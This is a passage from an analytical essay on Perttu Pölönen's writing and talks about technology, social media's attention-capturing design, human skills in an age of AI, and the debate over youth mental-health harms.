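The opening slides differ from the book on a larger point, whether technology is neutral. In *Future Skills* he called it "a neutral tool" that is good or bad depending on how people use it. In Dubrovnik he began with the plough, which made farming easier and produced surplus food. He says people then built fortifications to protect the food, and societies changed their ideas about the value of men and women because ploughing took upper-body strength. He expects AI to change which professions people respect in a similar way, and concludes that any new tool can "shape what is considered to be valuable and why". If so, technology is hardly neutral, even when people use it with good intentions.

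### Do these abilities remain human?

Pölönen says that machines cannot be compassionate or creative or understand a child, and he assumes that people will keep wanting these things from other people. He does not separate the two claims, but the second could be true even if the first is false.

His own book contains a good argument against the first. He writes that inventors learned to fly once they stopped copying how birds flap, and that an artificial intelligence doesn't need to think like a human either. By the same reasoning, a machine doesn't need to feel compassion, or to have had a childhood, to say something that comforts a person.

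*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert human responders* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 participants read accounts of people's good and bad experiences and compared replies written by AI and by humans. Participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate and preferred them, even when the human writers were trained crisis responders or when participants knew which replies came from AI. But the participants were onlookers judging short texts, and Pölönen's idea of compassion also includes touch, eye contact and staying with someone.

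AI has also done well at teaching. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, tested 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student learned one topic at home with an AI tutor and another in a class where they solved problems with instructors. The median student learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. The researchers had designed the tutor around good teaching practice, and the students were motivated adults, so the trial is little evidence of how well it would work for young children who are less motivated. But it does show that a machine can do much of the explaining, so Pölönen's case depends on the care and attention a teacher gives.

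The evidence for the second claim is stronger. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants received replies about emotional situations in their own lives. AI wrote the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written them. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed this, and those who suspected that the supposed human had used AI felt less supported.

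These results are compatible with the onlookers' preference for AI. A machine may choose better words, but people may still value the same words more when they come from someone who has given them time and attention. This explanation fits "trust" and "body" better than most of the twelve pairs, since both depend partly on who is present and who will answer for a mistake. It also narrows Pölönen's claim, because people who want comfort from a person may not care who wrote their insurance letter.

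Employers do say they want human skills. The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* surveyed more than 1,000 employers, which together have over 14 million workers. About 69% called analytical thinking a core skill for their workforce, 61% leadership and social influence, 57% creative thinking, and 50% empathy and active listening. But they expected technical skills to grow fastest in importance by 2030, led by AI and big data. The skills employers name in a survey may also differ from the ones they pay for.

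The economist David Deming found in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017) that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the American workforce between 1980 and 2012. Jobs requiring a lot of mathematics but little social interaction shrank by 3.3 points. Employment and wages grew especially strongly in jobs that required both kinds of skill. Deming's data end long before ChatGPT, but they support Pölönen's view that social skills gain value as computers spread. They fit less well with his idea that work is moving from the head to the heart, because the workers who did best needed both mathematical and social skills.

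## Social media and AI: the later book, talks and present work

In the 2010s Pölönen wrote about social media mainly as an opportunity. In his column for the University of the Arts Helsinki, *It is the best time in history to be an artist*, he reckoned that a song of his played on the radio would get more plays than Mozart had in a lifetime, and that through social media he could reach more people than any artist of the past. The column is undated, but he probably wrote it between 2017 and 2019, since he mentions his composition degree and his time in Silicon Valley and writes of artists "in the 2010s". In 2020 he was still hopeful, telling Helminen in an interview about the pandemic that disruption creates more than it destroys.

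He took a much darker view of the same platforms in his third book, *Saisinko huomiosi?* (2024), whose title means "May I have your attention?". His literary agency, Ahlback Agency, offers it abroad as *The Digital Spell*. The agency's page for the book, also titled *The Digital Spell*, gives its year as 2023, while the agency's prize announcement, *THE DIGITAL SPELL by Perttu Pölönen nominated for the 2024 Finlandia Prize*, gives both 2023 and 2024. The copyright notice in the book confirms 2024. The biography in City of Oulu's *Social Media and Digitalization in Entrepreneurship*, teaching materials dated 1 March 2024, also fits that date, since it still credits him with only two books.

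### The magician's tricks

Pölönen compares the social media industry to a magician. A magician knows the limits of people's short-term memory and reaction speed, and gets them to watch one hand while the other does the trick, which works on intelligent people too. Food companies exploited human weaknesses before, with sugar, fat and salt, but social media companies control the channels people use to get information and form their picture of the world. Pölönen finds it unprecedented that a few dozen executives direct the attention of billions of people while much of the public could not explain even roughly how the internet works.

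These executives decide what the recommendation software should aim for, such as the longest possible visit, and the software picks the posts that each person sees. Pölönen's claim fairly describes that power, although users and the people who make the posts also influence the result. He acknowledges that he concentrates on problems and does not treat the platforms even-handedly. He also says that the book is not against technology and that the world was no better before.

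One technique he describes is unpredictable reward. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner put pigeons and rats in a box with a button or lever that released food. When every press brought food, a pigeon pressed until it had eaten enough. When the amount varied at random and was sometimes nothing, the bird pecked furiously and overate. Pölönen sees the same pattern in people who check their phones. A buzz may mean a cat video or a warning of a nuclear attack, and the owner has to look to find out. He writes that even the gesture for refreshing a feed imitates stretching a spring and letting it go.

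He admits that scholars dispute whether Skinner's findings apply to people, and cites the linguist Noam Chomsky's attack on them. His human evidence is a 2019 analysis of more than a million posts by over 4,000 users, in which the researchers concluded that people try to maximise their likes much as the animals maximised their food. The analysis supports the idea that likes influence what people do online. It is weaker evidence that likes are addictive, because people also respond to rewards in harmless activities. A cook, for example, will probably repeat a dish that guests praise.

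Designers also try to remove pauses, a point for which Pölönen draws on the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll's research on gambling. Casino planners avoided right-angled turns because visitors might stop at one and think about where they were going. When manufacturers replaced the lever on slot machines with a button, the number of games per machine rose from 300 an hour to between 600 and 800. Gamblers told Schüll about a "zone" in which everything else disappeared, and some did not want a big win because it would disturb them. An endless news feed similarly removes the pause that comes when a newspaper reader reaches the last page and has to find something else to do.

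A third technique is the menu, which can steer people without telling them anything false. In his Finnish slides on AI, Pölönen imagines friends wondering where to continue their evening. Once they take out a phone, their question becomes which bar has the best photographs, reviews or marketing. *Kehitys ja sen hinta* (2025), a Seinäjoki University of Applied Sciences (SeAMK) article about the book and a talk he gave there, has a similar example, in which a restaurant missing from an app does not exist for someone using it to find lunch. Pölönen advises people to ask what is missing from a menu and what its provider wants.

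He traces the spread of such methods to BJ Fogg, who founded the Persuasive Technology Lab at Stanford University in 1998. Persuasive technology means apps and devices designed to change what their users think or do, including step counters and sleep trackers that many people are glad to have. In 2007 Fogg told his students to build apps for Facebook. Within ten weeks the apps had 16 million users and had earned a million dollars from advertising. The most popular one let people rate their friends' looks. Fogg had written in 1998 that designers should never steer people towards anything the designers themselves would not want to be steered towards, but Pölönen thinks the students forgot this warning when they used his methods.

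Pölönen thinks money explains why some apps manipulate people and others do not. Microsoft Word does not send a notification when it finds a missing comma, and the makers of a video-call app earn nothing extra from a long call. Companies that sell advertising, by contrast, earn more when people stay longer. This explains a good deal, but not everything. Pölönen also mentions people who watch Netflix until the early hours, and Netflix built that habit on subscriptions, years before it sold advertising. Charging users would therefore remove only one of the reasons companies have to hold their attention.

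### From habits to values

The book's more ambitious claim is that technology changes what people want as well as how they spend their time. Pölönen's slides pair ordinary activities with the numbers apps attach to them: time outdoors with a step count, sleep with an alertness score, a conversation with a "streak" of consecutive days, and an idea with a number of likes. In his Seinäjoki talk he described people who go for another walk to reach their watch's target rather than simply to feel good. He said that people are losing touch with their bodies' signals and relying on devices to know how they feel.

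These examples illustrate the idea clearly, but they do not show how common the change is. A target can also get an inactive person walking, and after a month that person may enjoy it for its own sake. Pölönen accepts in the book that counting steps and measuring sleep have helped many people. His point is stronger where the number is a poor substitute for the goal, as likes are for the quality of an idea.

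In his 2024 book, according to SeAMK, Pölönen writes that all inventions carry values and that their defenders call them neutral. He had therefore dropped the idea of technology as a neutral tool before his Dubrovnik talk, although he still calls video-call and note-taking apps neutral in the same book.

### What he would do about it

Pölönen says in his introduction that tricks lose their power once people recognise them, but he largely retracts this in the next paragraph. He writes that knowing about sugar and salt has not stopped people craving them, and that an optical illusion still works after someone has explained it. He concludes that a discussion of persuasive technology must also cover law and the responsibility of companies.

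His advice to individuals fits the second view, because it relies more on inconvenience than on knowledge. He recommends using old, limited devices, turning the phone's screen grey, and taking apps off the home screen so the user has to search for them. Each restores a little of the pause that designers removed. These measures are inexpensive and easy to reverse, but they leave the work to the user.

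He wants designers to use the same techniques for better purposes, such as helping people save money, recycle, or learn in a way that suits them. He would replace Silicon Valley's motto "move fast and break things" with one about moving slowly and repairing what has been broken. But someone has to decide which purposes are better. An app that nudges people to put money into a pension may suit a well-paid employee but be a nuisance to someone who needs the money for rent. Fogg's rule does not settle this, since the designer may be the well-paid employee.

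### The Finlandia nomination

On 5 November 2024 the book was one of six nominated for the €30,000 Finlandia Prize for non-fiction, part of Finland's best-known set of literary awards. Suomen Kirjasäätiö, the Finnish book foundation, published the jury's reasons in *Tietokirjallisuuden Finlandia-palkintoehdokkaat perustelut 2024* (2024). The jurors said that the book exposes the magician's tricks without becoming cynical, praised its engaging style, and thought it pointed towards an internet built on human values. Much of this wording comes from Pölönen's own introduction. The nomination recognises the writing and the subject, but the jurors did not comment on the strength of the evidence.

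The politician Pekka Haavisto chose the winner and explained his choice on 27 November in *Tietokirjallisuuden valitsija Pekka Haaviston puhe* (2024). He gave the prize to *Suuri valhe vammaisuudesta* ("The great lie about disability"), by Sofia Tawast and Riikka Leinonen, and said it had taught him something on almost every page. His only comment on Pölönen's book was that it took readers into a topical world where machines predict the future of a relationship better than therapists do.

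Pölönen reads the twelve-hour audiobook of *Saisinko huomiosi* himself, and it averages 4.4 out of 5 from 208 ratings on the subscription service Nextory. The book has had less success abroad than *Future Skills*. The agency has samples in English and German but lists no sale of rights outside Finland.

### The dispute over harm

The agency presents mental health problems, shorter attention spans, polarisation and loneliness as outcomes of social media. According to SeAMK, Pölönen writes in the book that anxiety among young Americans rose by 40% between 2009 and 2019. That figure probably comes from a well-known American school survey, which found a 40% rise in persistent sadness or hopelessness, which is related to anxiety but not the same. The spread of smartphones and distress in the same decade does not prove that one caused the other.

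Lauri Hietajärvi, who lectures in educational psychology at the University of Helsinki and studies young people's media use, doubts that the connection is strong. In *Kohti lapsiturvallista medialeikkikenttää*, an episode of the schools podcast Kouluilta, he accepts that more young people have symptoms of poor mental health, but says no study has found that media use explains much of this. He also objects to measuring "screen time", because it lumps very different activities together. He considers chatting with a friend online ordinary social life, as valuable as talking face to face. Pupils who use social media for their studies tend to do better at school. Passive scrolling, the habit that worries Pölönen most, wastes time but has little demonstrated effect on wellbeing. Hietajärvi thinks the serious danger comes from other people, who may bully children or groom them for abuse.

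People who treat young patients may see this differently. *New non-fiction book offers practical ways to break free from digital addiction* (2026), from Western Uusimaa Wellbeing Services County, presents a guide by two Finnish experts, Miettinen and Kosola, who have both done research and worked with young people. They say that digital addiction is a growing problem and that school and student health services had already noticed the change by the late 2010s.

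Both accounts could be correct. Health workers meet the young people who are worst affected, whereas a survey of thousands of pupils gives an average, and a small average effect can hide serious harm to a few. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Teenagers who spend hours scrolling may become unhappy, but unhappy teenagers may also scroll more, and loneliness or another problem could cause both. Researchers can ask a randomly chosen group to give up social media for a few weeks, but the participants know what they have given up, and their friends are still online. If phones have changed the social life of a whole class, even a pupil who hardly uses one is affected, and a comparison of heavy and light users will miss that effect.

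Pölönen's general claim that social media has damaged mental health is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. His claims about attention are partly easier to defend, because notifications plainly interrupt people who are trying to concentrate. But researchers would have to test the same people over several years to show that they have lost some of their ability to concentrate even with the phone switched off.

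The two sides are closer on what to do. Hietajärvi also recommends turning off notifications and leaving the phone in another room, because people are lazy and effort puts them off. He says that companies do all they can to make self-control difficult, and hopes that legislators will help. In 2025 the Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future published Ruckenstein, Uski and colleagues' *Sosiaalinen media ja digitaalinen arki*, which covers children, young people and families. Its first chapter is about how social media and algorithms shape people's view of the world, which is also Pölönen's subject.

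### Talks on AI

Pölönen also applied the argument about values to AI. On 27 March 2025 he spoke in Seinäjoki at *Teknologia Nyt!* ("Technology now!"), an event run by a regional technology project. He used the example of the plough, as he later did in Dubrovnik, and said that larger harvests had also led to bigger communities and specialised trades. He told the audience that every invention has unforeseen effects, and that people must be ready to accept them or repair the damage.

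He takes the comparison further in his Finnish slides, which a property owners' association in south-west Finland has put online. Farmers had to tame animals to pull the plough, and he says it is hard for people to value an animal they have to beat. He expects the "taming" of AI to change how people relate to one another, because someone may become closer to a chatbot than to any human being. He calls these attachments synthetic relationships.

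The comparison with the plough is a useful reminder that a tool's largest effects may have little to do with its purpose, but it is a weak forecast because nobody yet knows what AI's consequences will be. Pölönen can choose the known consequences of the plough that suit his argument, and a more optimistic speaker could talk about the end of famine instead.

In Seinäjoki, Pölönen also said that working for something gives people a sense of meaning and that constant ease leaves them empty. Generative AI now makes songs, paintings and novels on request, faster and more easily than any person. He asked whether audiences will still want culture that people have laboured over, or will settle for what algorithms produce and become onlookers.

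Music offers a partial answer. The streaming service Deezer has reported receiving tens of thousands of fully AI-generated tracks a day. These tracks make up only a small share of streams, and Deezer has found most of those streams to be fraudulent, so the real audience is even smaller. The figures show that making a song without effort is much easier than finding it an audience. They do not show that listeners care about effort, though Pölönen might take comfort from them. Deezer labels AI tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, which makes them harder to find, and most songs by unknown human musicians also get few plays.

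His own invention, MusiClock, complicates the argument. He designed it to spare beginners the dull work of learning scales, and its app lets them immediately play something that sounds right. He presumably thinks that some effort is worth sparing people and some is not, which is reasonable. A pupil who improvises with the app still chooses the notes, while someone who asks AI for a finished song may choose very little. But he does not say how to tell the two kinds of effort apart, and it would be hard to classify the work of a composer who uses AI to try out twenty endings and then writes the twenty-first herself.

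### Decisions, regulation and safety

Pölönen told the Seinäjoki audience that people now have to work out which decisions to hand over to AI and where a human being still matters. The article on his talk doesn't list such decisions or give a rule for choosing them. The closest he comes to a method is a set of ten questions at the end of his Finnish slides. They include what kind of person a technology will make its user, whether it allows impulsive behaviour, whether its points and likes will change the user's goals, and how an intelligent system has taken account of ethnicity, age, disability or a criminal record.

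These questions could be very useful to someone considering a chatbot as a confidant, but they are less useful to a city council deciding whether software should rank housing applicants. The question about ethnicity and disability would apply, but the council would also need to know how often the system is wrong, who can overrule it, and where a rejected applicant can appeal. Pölönen writes mainly for people choosing technology for themselves, but other people make many of the most important decisions about AI for them.

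He has said more about regulating social media than about regulating AI. In *Saisinko huomiosi?* he argues that better design and suitable regulation could help repair the damage already done, and he devotes a chapter to law, corporate culture and power. In one section he asks whether "we" must become like China to cope with China. In his slides on AI, he warns of automated lobbying, cyberattacks, blackmail and exploitation of loopholes. He is concerned that AI will automate tasks that carry moral responsibility.

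In all four cases, people use AI to do harm or gain an unfair advantage. AI safety researchers also worry about systems that act against their makers' intentions, but Pölönen seems to have said little about this in public. He also does not appear to have taken a position on any particular AI law, independent testing of powerful models, or whether companies should slow down. Organisers who book him for a talk on AI can expect him to discuss culture and values, not to present a policy programme.

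### Work in 2025 and 2026

Speaking is the only work Pölönen is clearly documented as doing in 2025 and 2026. He spoke in Seinäjoki in March 2025 and gave the WorldSkills keynote in Dubrovnik that October. The only evidence for 2026 is a speaker bureau's sheet, *Perttu Polonen*, which has a 2026 copyright line and still offers him for bookings. It is weak evidence of how busy he is, because a bureau can update the copyright line without changing anything else. The text looks old, since it advertises "disruptive thinking from Silicon Valley", whereas in his latest book he calls for a change in Silicon Valley's culture.

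His agency lists no book after *Saisinko huomiosi?*. Nextory lists four titles only because it includes the English edition of the first. There is no record of a new composition, company or public campaign from either year, though he may well have unannounced projects.
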